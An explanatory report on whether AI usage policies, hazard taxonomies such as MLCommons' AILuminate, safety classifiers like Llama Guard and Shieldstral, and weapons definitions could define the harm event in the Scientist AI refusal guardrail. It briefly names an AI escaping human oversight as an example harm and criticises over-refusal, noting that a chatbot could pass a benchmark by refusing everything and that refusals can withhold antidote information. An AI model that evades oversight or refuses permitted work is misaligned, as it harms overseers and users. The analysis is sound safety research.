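# Existing AI Hazard Taxonomies and Weapons Lists as Definitions of Harm for AI Refusal Estimates

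## What a refusal based on estimated harm needs from a definition of harm

AI companies build their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a bomb. Most refusals today happen because the chatbot, or a second model that monitors it, classifies the text of a question or an answer as belonging to a forbidden category. Some researchers have proposed that the system instead estimate how probable a particular harm would be if it gave the answer, and withhold the answer if that probability is too high.

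A refusal based on estimated harm needs a harm predicate, which is a statement of harm that is true or false of a situation and so can be given a probability. Many definitions of harm already exist. AI developers publish usage policies that set out what customers may not do with a model. Researchers and companies have drawn up hazard taxonomies, which are sets of named harm categories used to test and filter answers. Governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens and chemicals, treaties and criminal statutes define weapons, and some recent AI laws set a number of deaths or a sum of money above which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. Their drafters wrote most of these for other purposes. Whether any of them could serve as the event in a forecast depends on how the forecast works.

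### The predictor and its guardrail

The most detailed proposal for this is Scientist AI, from a group around Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build this kind of AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have put CA$300 million into it, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

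The design centres on a predictor, an AI that takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true, without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. Ordinary language models instead assign probabilities to words. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that users of such a model can only find out what a person would say, which may be false or deceptive. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the predictor's training data therefore distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". The designers want the predictor's probabilities to be calibrated, so that events it rates at 10% happen about one time in ten.

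A predictor with no goals can still give dangerous information to someone who would misuse it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists designing bioweapons and improving explosives among the possible misuses. It proposes a guardrail in which another instance of the predictor estimates the harm an answer could do, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al.) proposes the same check, along with restricted access.

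### Two versions of the rule

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out the mathematics for the simpler version, which the 2025 proposal then applied to answers. Harm is a variable H with two values, 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. The guardrail rejects a proposed action when

P(H = 1 | a, D) > C

Here a is the action (giving an answer counts as one), D is the data the system has seen, and C is a threshold the designers pick. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for judging each case as it comes because safety tests before release are spot checks. A model can pass all of them and still do harm in a situation no tester tried.

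Several theories of the world may fit the data but disagree about the harm, and nobody knows which is correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore also studied stricter guardrails, which use the highest harm estimate from any theory, with some discount for less plausible theories. They tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded and ended the game if a pull paid out more than a set limit. The strictest settings rejected almost every lever. At C = 0.1, however, even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of at least one.

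The simulation also shows that estimating harm is much easier when H can be defined in one line. Harm there meant a payout above the limit, so nobody could dispute whether it had occurred.

In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, changed the rule from an absolute level of risk to a comparison. Leaving aside some notation, the system computes

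Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(noprediction))

and withholds the answer if Δ ≥ α. The symbols mean the following.

- Q is the predictor, and Q(H | ...) is the probability it gives to H under the conditions after the bar.
- H is the harm event, the particular outcome in the world whose probability the estimate is about.
- q is the answer that the system is about to give, itself a probability for the statement in the user's question.
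- c is the context: the background to the question and, if the designers wish, a history of earlier questions.
- do(...) comes from the mathematics of causation. It means that the system sets the output one way or the other and works out what follows. Merely observing that an answer went out could be misleading, since the fact of its release might be evidence that the question was innocent.
- noprediction is the symbol that the system returns when it abstains.
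- logit p is the log-odds of p, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p).
- α is the threshold for a single answer, zero or higher.

Log-odds make changes to very small probabilities visible. If an answer raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million, the log-odds go up by 0.69. Adding the same one in a million to a 50% chance raises them by only 0.000004.

Switching to a comparison can change whether the system refuses. LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain unnamed steps will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance of success, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of a harmful event if the answer is released, and the system abstains. The example doesn't give the chance of harm if the system stays silent. If that chance were 0.1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 6.1. If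 it were 29%, because the user already had nearly everything needed, the rise would be only 0.05, and the newer rule might well let the answer through. The older rule would refuse in both cases for any C below 30%.

A separate limit, A_safe, restricts how far the whole run of answers may raise the log-odds of H above what they would be if the system never answered. Many small permitted increases can add up, as they did on the gambling machine. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the deployer to show how the limit on each answer relates to A_safe.

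### What the designers leave open

Neither version contains a definition of harm. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to the system's designers, calling it an "important and very difficult normative question". They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would by itself arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem. They do not think H has to be that good, because it is used only in the guardrail and in their analysis of the system, so training gives the predictor no incentive to find gaps in it.

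That defence is reasonable for the predictor but weaker against people, who can apply optimisation pressure of their own. A user who meets a refusal can rephrase the question, split it into parts, or aim at a harm that the wording of H misses.

The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor which, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. It does not cover deliberate misuse by such users. The reasoning behind the bound would also be hard to extend to them, because it applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, severely damaging the mental health of 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Someone trying to make a weapon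 might need only one missing step, which the predictor could supply through one wrong judgement.

The other examples of H in the paper are an AI that escapes human oversight and an AI that brings about a concentration of money, computing power or political influence "beyond a specified threshold". None of the examples involves a weapon, so the misuse that helped motivate the guardrail in 2025, with bioweapons first on the list, still has no corresponding harm event. The 2024 paper is no more specific. In it, Bengio and colleagues accept any harm that has a yes-or-no form, and they list turning a written safety rule into a variable with probabilities as an open problem. They say that labelling enough examples by hand is impractical, and they would rather have the system learn to interpret ordinary sentences and assign a probability to each possible reading.

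A designer who had to fill in H for weapons could draw on earlier work. Other people have already had to decide which chemicals to control and what makes an object a weapon, and have dealt with the consequences, so their definitions are worth examining.

### Labelling a text and forecasting an event

Many of those definitions, especially the ones written for AI systems, apply to text. A safety classifier, for instance, is a model that reads a question or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe under a set of categories. It uses only the text and those categories. A forecast of harm also depends on facts outside the text, such as who will read the answer, what they already know, what they will try to do with it and whether they will succeed. A classifier may therefore label a thriller's page about poison unsafe when no poisoner could use it, or label a dull question about delivery times safe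 when the answer would give a poisoner the last piece of information they need.

Bengio and colleagues build the distinction into the 2025 design, which computes the probability of an event separately from the probability of the words that describe it. But a designer could still use a text category as H in the formula. Suppose H is "this answer contains information about nerve agents". H is then true if the system releases such an answer and false if it abstains, so the difference in log-odds is as large as it can be. (The 2026 paper keeps it finite by clipping probabilities to a range just inside 0 and 1.) The forecaster would act as a text classifier, but with more computation than a classifier needs. At any sensible value of α, it would withhold every answer that fits the description, whatever happened afterwards in the world.

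Text has the advantage that a reader can inspect it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite string, a computable guard that checks outputs can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A ban on certain words meets that condition, so a filter can enforce it with certainty, but the presence of those words matters less than whether the output enables a chemical attack. Enabling an attack is not a property of a string of characters, so a forecast can give only a probability of it.

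Events pose their own difficulty because people learn of them through records. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one on which H = 1 when harm has occurred and one on which H = 1 when somebody has recorded it. As long as the recording works, both theories fit any data equally well. A designer who wants to prevent poisonings, not just records of them, has to word H so that it refers to the poisonings themselves.

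### Five questions to ask of a definition

The form of the rule suggests five questions. Most of the reasons behind them come from the Scientist AI papers, but the questions are not a published checklist.

1. What does the definition classify? It might be a use of a model, an answer, an item such as a chemical, a purpose, or an outcome. The rule needs an outcome, since it works by comparing what happens after an answer with what happens after silence. A definition of an item can still supply a part of one, as in "someone acquires a chemical on this list".

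2. Can it be true or false of the world? The predictor works on statements that are one or the other. "Red is the best color" does not qualify in the 2026 design, which would store it only as a record that somebody said it. "Do not help people to build weapons" fails for a different reason, because it is an instruction. A usable statement also needs a period and often a place, as the one about rain in Montreal has. Over a long enough stretch of time, almost any crime becomes close to certain.

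3. Whose intent does it require? Many definitions of weapons and of misuse turn on what somebody means to do. Bengio and colleagues count intentions among the things that nobody can observe, but the predictor can still give them probabilities. The harder part may be to settle whose intention counts. The person who asks, the person who later gets hold of the answer and the person who makes the weapon could be three different people, and only one of them has typed anything.

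4. How severe must the harm be? The examples in the 2026 paper leave this blank, with "N" users and an unspecified threshold. The size of the harm also affects the arithmetic. Take H to be "someone, somewhere, dies of poisoning this year". That is practically certain whatever the system answers, so both probabilities sit at the top of the clipped range, the difference is zero, and every answer gets through, including the worst.

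5. How does the AI's contribution enter? The rule already subtracts the risk that would exist without the answer. Many definitions have causal words of their own, such as "assist" or "enable", and these can interfere with the subtraction. Let H be "someone uses this answer to make a weapon". Under abstention that is impossible, so even a one-in-a-million chance under release can look like an enormous increase, although the same person might have made the same weapon from a textbook. "Someone makes a weapon" avoids the problem and leaves the comparison to do its work.

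### The antidote question

One harmless request will serve as a test for every definition. A hospital pharmacist asks how much nerve-agent antidote to stock. Nerve agents are chemical weapons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. Atropine, one of the standard antidotes, also treats poisoning by some pesticides, so a hospital may need it even if there is never an attack. To use the predictor, the pharmacist would rephrase the question as a statement, such as that 200 doses would last this hospital through the first day after a nerve-agent release in its city. The system might give that statement a probability of 0.7.

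Whether the system releases the answer depends on H. If H is "someone kills people with a nerve agent in this country within five years", the answer barely changes its probability. If H is "someone dies of nerve-agent poisoning" over the same period, the answer makes it slightly less likely, because a hospital with enough antidote saves patients. The system would release the answer in both cases, provided α is far enough above zero to allow for small errors in the estimate. If H is a text category, the outcome depends on how its drafters worded it, and a question about nerve agents, doses and mass casualties contains many suspicious words.

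A refusal here could itself cause harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that withholding permissible information may keep people from finding a remedy for a danger, which here would be an antidote. Bengio and colleagues' rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and they note that the threshold needs separate analysis wherever silence carries a risk. Comparing answering with abstaining does not automatically fix this, because the comparison counts only the harm named in H. If H covers only attacks, neither side of the comparison counts a patient who dies of pesticide poisoning because the pharmacy ran out of atropine.

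## Usage policies define harm as a forbidden use

A usage policy is part of the contract between an AI developer and its customers, written into the terms of service or, for downloadable models, the licence. It also affects what the models refuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that many developers train their models on human feedback to make policy-breaking outputs less likely. The usage policy is therefore the closest thing many chatbots have to an official definition of harm, and a designer who had to define H might reasonably start with it.

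### Four policies on weapons

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have one line on weapons. Customers may not use the services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE means chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has six points on weapons. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons at every stage from design to deployment. Others forbid users to mount weapons on drones, develop targeting software, or make a biological or chemical agent deadlier or harder to detect. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and publishes machine-written summaries of them.

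Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention weapons. Using AI to help build a bomb would fall under its general bans on content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal activities.

ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, has a copy of Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Meta forbids users to help with "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". Its examples include military uses, guns, and anything subject to US arms-export rules or to the US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. Of these laws, Meta's *Use Policy* for the older Llama 3 cites only the export rules. Developers who use Meta's models through its online service agree to a separate policy, under terms that ConductAtlas recorded in August 2026.

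| Developer | Forbidden acts | Weapons named | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop, procure, use | Conventional weapons, CBRNE | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Design, produce, modify, test, operate, deploy; acquire (for conventional weapons, only if illegal) | Weapons in general, armed drones, explosives, CBRN and precursors | Tailored contracts for some governments |
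| Google | Generate or distribute content that facilitates violence, terrorism or crime | None | Science, education, documentary, art, or a larger public benefit |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Engage in, promote, incite, facilitate, help to plan | Guns, illegal weapons, items under three US legal regimes | Case by case, on request |

The policies differ even on ordinary requests, such as a farmer asking a chatbot which hunting rifle to buy. Read literally, OpenAI's line forbids this, because a rifle is a conventional weapon and buying one is procurement. Meta's clause forbids it too, since it lists guns without qualification. Anthropic's policy forbids only illegal purchases, and nothing in Google's policy applies. OpenAI and Meta presumably don't mean to stop farmers from buying rifles. A person enforcing either rule would use common sense, but a predictor that took the wording as H would have to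 estimate how much common sense to apply.

Most of the exceptions depend on who the customer is. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply before it exempts anyone. It requires review and approval for all national security work. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions to a government customer's legal authority if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It also lets security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. Meta invites researchers and government agencies, in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, to ask about uses that the Llama licence prohibits.

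Approval determines whether a customer has broken the rule, but it doesn't affect how many people a weapon kills. If a designer copied the rule and its exceptions into H, whether a death counted as harm could depend on a contract.

### Why developers write rules about conduct

Developers have good reasons for writing their rules this way. A contract can govern only the conduct of the people who agree to it. No company can promise that nobody will ever make a nerve agent, but it can close the account of a customer who tries. Anthropic's penalties escalate from a warning to termination. Google explains on its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, that users can lose access after repeated violations, and that they can appeal. For developers who build on its Gemini models, Google's *Abuse monitoring* adds manual checks on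 projects that consistently look suspicious. Reviewers can therefore judge a pattern of behaviour, which gives them much more information than a single question would.

Companies can also change these rules faster than governments could amend a treaty. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. When Anthropic added a section on computer attacks in September 2025, it explained in its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had created new risks of malware and large-scale abuse.

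The weapons wording has changed too. Before September 2025, Anthropic banned work on weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The September revision added high-yield explosives and CBRN weapons by name. The version ConductAtlas captured in the first half of 2026 kept the older phrase, but the November text replaced it with "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", which more clearly covers a weapon meant only to destroy buildings.

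In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing or using weapons, according to *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. OpenAI's current rule on weapons already appeared in its *Usage policies* (2025), so the latest revision did not change it.

Customers can also press for changes. According to ConductAtlas, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 because the company would not remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bargaining over terms is normal in a contract, but it would be a serious weakness in a safety estimate, because a powerful customer could lower the estimated risk by negotiating a narrower definition of harm. Frequent rewording is a problem even without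 bargaining, because two years of forecasts are hard to check against outcomes if H meant something different in each.

Enforcement by account doesn't work for models that people run on their own machines. Meta acknowledges in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model. After Reuters reported that the Chinese military had built tools with Llama, Meta replied that its policy did not allow this. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* called that reply meaningless because Meta had released the model openly and could not prevent misuse.

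### How much the policies agree

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most detailed comparison here, and it is older than all four of these texts. Researchers from ten institutions went line by line through 16 policies from nine companies, as well as eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China. They listed each risk that a document mentioned and grouped similar ones. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model would invent entries.

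The resulting taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests based on the taxonomy, gives the same figures, and the subtotals add up. However, the researchers created 132 of the 314 categories by combining lists. They paired each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data to get 72 categories, and each discriminatory act with each protected group to get 60. The total therefore overstates how many separate things companies and governments had thought to forbid.

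Only four of the 45 third-level categories appeared in every company's policy. Two covered privacy, one covered harassment, and one was a catch-all for other crimes. The companies agreed even less on the details. The researchers distinguished 11 kinds of harassment, such as threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. The researchers also report seven categories common to the three governments, but their text lists ten, none of which is specifically about weapons.

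The study also covers the 2024 policies of developers outside the United States. The French company Mistral had no specific rules on societal harms such as political manipulation and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu covered about 90% of the categories in China's rules for generative AI. DeepSeek's policies were the most comprehensive in the study, but the researchers warn that wide coverage isn't always good, because some of what Chinese regulators require, such as preventing "subverting state power", amounts to censorship. If a designer built H by pooling everything that companies forbid, the guardrail could withhold answers because they might help someone criticise a government.

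### Turning a clause into an event

A designer would have to discard much of a usage policy before using it as H. Some rules mainly protect the company. Anthropic forbids its customers to resell access without permission or pay with stolen cards, and OpenAI forbids its customers to train competing models on its outputs. OpenAI gives a safety reason for its rule, saying the new model may gain the capabilities without the safeguards. Other rules restate the law. Anthropic bans violations of "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", and a predictor that used this rule as H would have to forecast breaches of every law that applies to any user.

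Anthropic's November 2026 policy also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company can enforce this by looking at how a customer behaved, but a forecaster would first have to decide what the harm is, which depends on whether an AI model can be harmed.

A few clauses come close to naming an outcome, such as Anthropic's ban on facilitating the destruction or disruption of power grids and water treatment plants. The weapons clauses are further from naming one. Most classify what a customer does, while Google's are about content. Whether a customer is using the service to develop a weapon is a matter of fact, but it depends on the customer's plans and later conduct, and none of the four policies explains how to infer those from a single question.

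Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask how a certain detonator works is building a bomb, and that all of them type the same words. The other 9,999 have complied with the policy. Anthropic allows for such cases when it tells users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". A company that is unsure about a user can keep monitoring the account and close it later, but a guardrail must allow or block the answer immediately, based on the question and any earlier ones its designers made available to it.

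If used as H, the clauses would also distort the comparison between answering and staying silent in the two ways described earlier. First, they set no minimum size of harm, and armies and arms factories are certain to develop, procure or use a conventional weapon this year. Second, they count only weapons made with the help of the company's own products, so the risk if the AI stays silent is practically zero.

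To see what a designer would have to add, take Anthropic's point on CBRN weapons and narrow it to chemical ones. A version that a predictor could use might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, a person or group not acting for a government produces, in Canada, enough of a chemical weapon to kill ten people.

The words "produces" and "chemical weapon" come from Anthropic's text. The designer has to choose the dates, the country and the number of deaths. The restriction to people outside government partly replaces the exceptions for approved customers, but it also excludes every state weapons programme, which another designer might want to include. The definition omits the words about using Anthropic's products, so the comparison can measure what the answer contributes.

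This H also omits most of the verbs in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic needs to forbid designing, testing and planning because closing an account after somebody had made the weapon would be too late. A forecast can leave these verbs out because an answer that helps someone design the weapon raises the chance that they will later produce it, and the estimate should reflect that. The pharmacist's question about antidotes would get an answer under this H, and none of the four policies forbids it.

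Anthropic's policy does not define "chemical weapon", and the term still needs a definition. Chlorine can kill ten people, but water companies keep it in bulk to disinfect drinking water. Meta cites a US statute instead of writing its own definition. A designer who doesn't want to cite a statute needs either a list of chemicals or a test of what their owner intends to do with them.

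## Hazard taxonomies and safety classifiers define harm as a kind of answer

AI researchers have also written definitions of harm for software to apply, and a designer might try these before turning to chemists or lawyers. Unlike usage policies, hazard taxonomies define harm by what the chatbot writes back, and they supply the categories for safety classifiers.

### The MLCommons taxonomy

Other developers have adopted a taxonomy from MLCommons, a non-profit that grew out of a project for measuring the speed of AI systems. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) set out a draft with 13 categories and had test questions ready for seven of them. A small group wrote the draft in ten weeks. They reviewed more than 25 earlier taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. Each category had to cover something that countries widely treat as illegal, or pose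 a heightened risk to society or to individuals. The draft lists helping someone develop indiscriminate weapons as an example of a risk to society.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 categories because elections became part of a broader category for specialised advice. The paper sorts the categories into three groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
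| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | Specialised advice (elections, finance, health, law), sexual content |

Physical hazards can lead to bodily harm. Nonphysical hazards probably won't, but can lead to crime or other damage. The grouping is rough, since arson and illegally making guns count as nonviolent crimes, which are grouped under nonphysical hazards. Contextual hazards depend on the product. For example, a company that makes a chatbot for adults may want it to write erotica, so testers can switch that category off.

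Version 1.1 of AILuminate added French, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). As of June 2026, MLCommons still described its safety test as covering 12 categories. It had also drafted a second test that used the same taxonomy for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

Ghosh and colleagues take their vocabulary from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes policy standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A bomb recipe is therefore a hazard, deaths from a bomb are a harm, and an estimate of risk would need to cover how likely the deaths are and how many there might be. The 2024 draft used the terms more loosely and equated harm with hazard in its selection criteria, which refer to "the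 harm that is caused by the models' response (i.e., the hazard)".

The taxonomy by Ghosh and colleagues is for hazardous content in answers, and they write that it "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A designer who used one of its categories as H would be using it in a way they never intended.

### Describing a weapon and enabling one

The weapons category in version 1.0 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with high-yield explosives. Its examples are nerve gas, anthrax, cobalt bombs, fission bombs and cluster munitions. An answer may describe the creation or use of these weapons and give facts about them, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation.

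Most of the crime categories have the same structure, though child sexual exploitation is stricter because a description alone is a violation. Without a line between describing something and enabling it, a chatbot could not explain the Manhattan Project or summarise a news report about a nerve-gas attack. But a description of how to make something also enables people to make it if it is detailed enough to follow.

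Ghosh and colleagues judge answers mainly by how common the knowledge in them is. They tell annotators, the people who label answers, to accept information that is generic and too indirect to act on, as they would from a search engine, unless the user shows malicious intent. Annotators should reject answers that go beyond such information and enable dangerous activities, even when the user seems innocent. An answer can go too far by including obscure or secret facts, or by assembling public ones into a plan of action. The Hustle's *How to measure AI's risky responses* gives the example of someone asking how a terrorist might make cyanide, where an answer may include information about cyanide but not a detailed recipe.

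"Encourage" and "endorse" raise a different problem, because an answer can endorse a weapon without helping anyone build it. Under a literal reading, an essay in favour of a national nuclear deterrent endorses the creation of fission bombs, though it's hard to imagine a government building one because a chatbot recommended it. A list of reaction conditions for a nerve agent endorses nothing and could do far more damage. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to praise weapons has good reason to forbid both kinds of answer, but a forecaster would care almost entirely about "enable".

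The weapons category is also limited to creation. In the 2024 draft, answers that encourage people to use such weapons count as violent crimes. Advice on stealing a nerve agent from a depot would presumably fall under theft, a nonviolent crime. The split matters little in a test, because annotators only have to decide whether an answer breaks any rule. But a designer who copied only the weapons category into H would miss a group that stole its weapon.

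The test questions cover less than the definitions do. The draft leaves out any question whose danger depends on who is asking, such as "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which could come from a parent or a predator. It also leaves out requests for general skills that someone might need to cause harm. The weapons questions don't involve terrorists or contain technical terms, so that the whole set could be published safely.

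The official test for version 1.0 has 12,000 questions, 1,000 for each category, which are kept secret so that developers can't train models to pass. All are written as if by malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom try simple tricks such as claiming to be safety researchers. None of these users resembles the hospital pharmacist, so a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. MLCommons concedes this in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* but expects such systems to be rare.

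### How Llama Guard applies the categories

Llama Guard is a safety classifier that developers can download from Meta and run alongside a chatbot. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes version 4, which handles images as well as text and has 14 categories, S1 to S14. The first 13 match the 2024 MLCommons draft one for one, apart from small changes in name and wording. S14 covers attempts to abuse code interpreters, the tools a chatbot uses to run programs.

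Meta's category S9, indiscriminate weapons, covers content that "enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction". Its examples are nearly the same as AILuminate's and include cluster munitions. For violent crimes and self-harm, Meta uses the longer wording "enables, encourages, or excuses", and it gives no reason for the difference. The shorter wording is better for forecasting refusals because an essay on nuclear deterrence would not count as harmful under it.

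Llama Guard is itself a language model, so a developer gives it the taxonomy as ordinary text. The prompt has four parts:

1. an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the user or the chatbot;
2. the list of categories, with or without their full definitions;
3. the conversation, which includes the user's question when the developer wants to check an answer;
4. a request for a verdict on the last message only.

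The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If it writes "unsafe", it lists the category codes, such as S9, on a second line.

A developer can also get a score from it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Because the verdict comes first, the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a classifier score. If the model gives "unsafe" 0.8 and "safe" 0.2, a developer would block the answer with a cut-off of 0.5 but allow it with a cut-off of 0.9. This 0.8 is the probability that the model writes a particular word, and isn't obviously the probability of any event outside the conversation.

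### Classifiers that read any policy

A fixed set of categories does not suit every product. Text that is normal in a tool for security researchers could be harmful on a mental-health platform. Meta lets developers rewrite Llama Guard's definitions in the prompt, but it trained the model on one particular set. Since 2025, several groups have instead built classifiers meant to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. These classifiers are more relevant to a refusal estimate, because a designer could in principle give them an H written for that purpose.

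According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier infers a policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, without being given the policy itself. Developers have to retrain the classifier when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes both the policy and the text to be classified as inputs, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can read the reasoning, change the wording of the policy and try again. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the model.

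OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting its classification of a text as correct only if every label was right. Both sizes of the model did better than gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that reasons from the policy. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so for subjects such as biology, OpenAI has small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant conversations and a reasoning model review them.

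Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, avoid the long reasoning by turning each policy into a yes/no question. Shieldstral is a small classifier adapted from one of Mistral's models. Its input consists of an instruction about how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to check. The model then compares only two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no". The score is

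s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words. If z_yes is higher by 2, s is about 0.88. Shieldstral flags the text when s passes 0.5, which happens whenever "yes" has the higher raw score.

Most of the work went into the training data, about 54 million examples. Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless texts into harmful ones of a specified type. They also often paired one text with two similar questions, only one of which it matches. The pairing forces the classifier to use the question, because judging only whether a text is harmful in general would give the wrong answer half the time.

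They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really do match the question, and recall is the share of matching texts that the classifier flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so F1 is low if either of them is low. When Calvi and colleagues trained a version of Shieldstral on public data alone, it had a precision of 90.8% but a recall of only 46.0%, which gives an F1 of 61.1%. It was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of what it should have caught. After they added the rewritten texts, precision fell to 75.9%, recall rose to 95.0%, and F1 reached 84.4%.

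The finished Shieldstral model scored 91.3% on a separate test with 52 narrow categories. Calvi and colleagues designed the test categories independently of the training categories, so the model could not have memorised them. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, but it is almost seven times larger and has to write out its reasoning. On the category for weapons of mass destruction, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 96.6%, Shieldstral 93.6% and Llama Guard 4 67.8%.

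A classifier that always answers "yes" is a better baseline for these figures than an F1 of zero. Before any safety training, the model underlying Shieldstral answered "no" to every question in the development set and was right 37.8% of the time. The correct answer was therefore "yes" for the other 62.2%, and always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 77%. The final test may have a different mix of answers, but a baseline near 77% is probably still better for judging the 91.3%. Against that baseline, Llama Guard 4's result on weapons looks very weak, although a test of unfamiliar policies is poorly suited to a model with fixed categories.

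It is less certain how much these models adapt to a new policy. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, built a classifier for the games platform Roblox, using more than 384,000 examples. They kept each source's categories instead of merging them, so that the model would learn to apply whichever definitions it was given. On a test based on Roblox's rules, which cover topics such as political figures and sending users to other sites, it scored an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

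But Nandwana and colleagues had generated many of the training examples from a policy document setting out the safety categories. When they trained a version without these examples, its score on the Roblox test fell to 20.3%. Much of the apparent adaptation seems to have come from training on similar examples. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without that training, scored 66.3%, so a capable model can apply a policy fairly well just by reading it. A designer with a newly written H should still test whether the classifier applies it as intended.

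### A score for practical danger

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), one of the new systems, is also meant to assess what might happen after the answer. It uses a debate between existing language models instead of training its own classifier. A search tool first finds relevant passages in policy documents, which can include the MLCommons taxonomy. One model then argues that the answer is dangerous and another defends it, normally for two rounds. A third, the judge, gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for breaking the written rules and one for practical threat.

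To show a practical threat, the attacking model has to describe a plausible path from the answer to real harm, taking into account the obstacles and the expertise needed. The defending model can reply that the information is easy to get legitimately. Forecasters of harm would consider much the same factors, but no other system described here scores them separately.

CourtGuard then adds the two scores. A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. An answer that opens a clear path to mass death but breaks no written rule gets 1 + 3 = 4, so it is rated borderline, the same as an answer that flagrantly breaks a rule but could hurt nobody. The designer of a refusal estimate would want to keep the practical score separate and replace its three levels with a probability.

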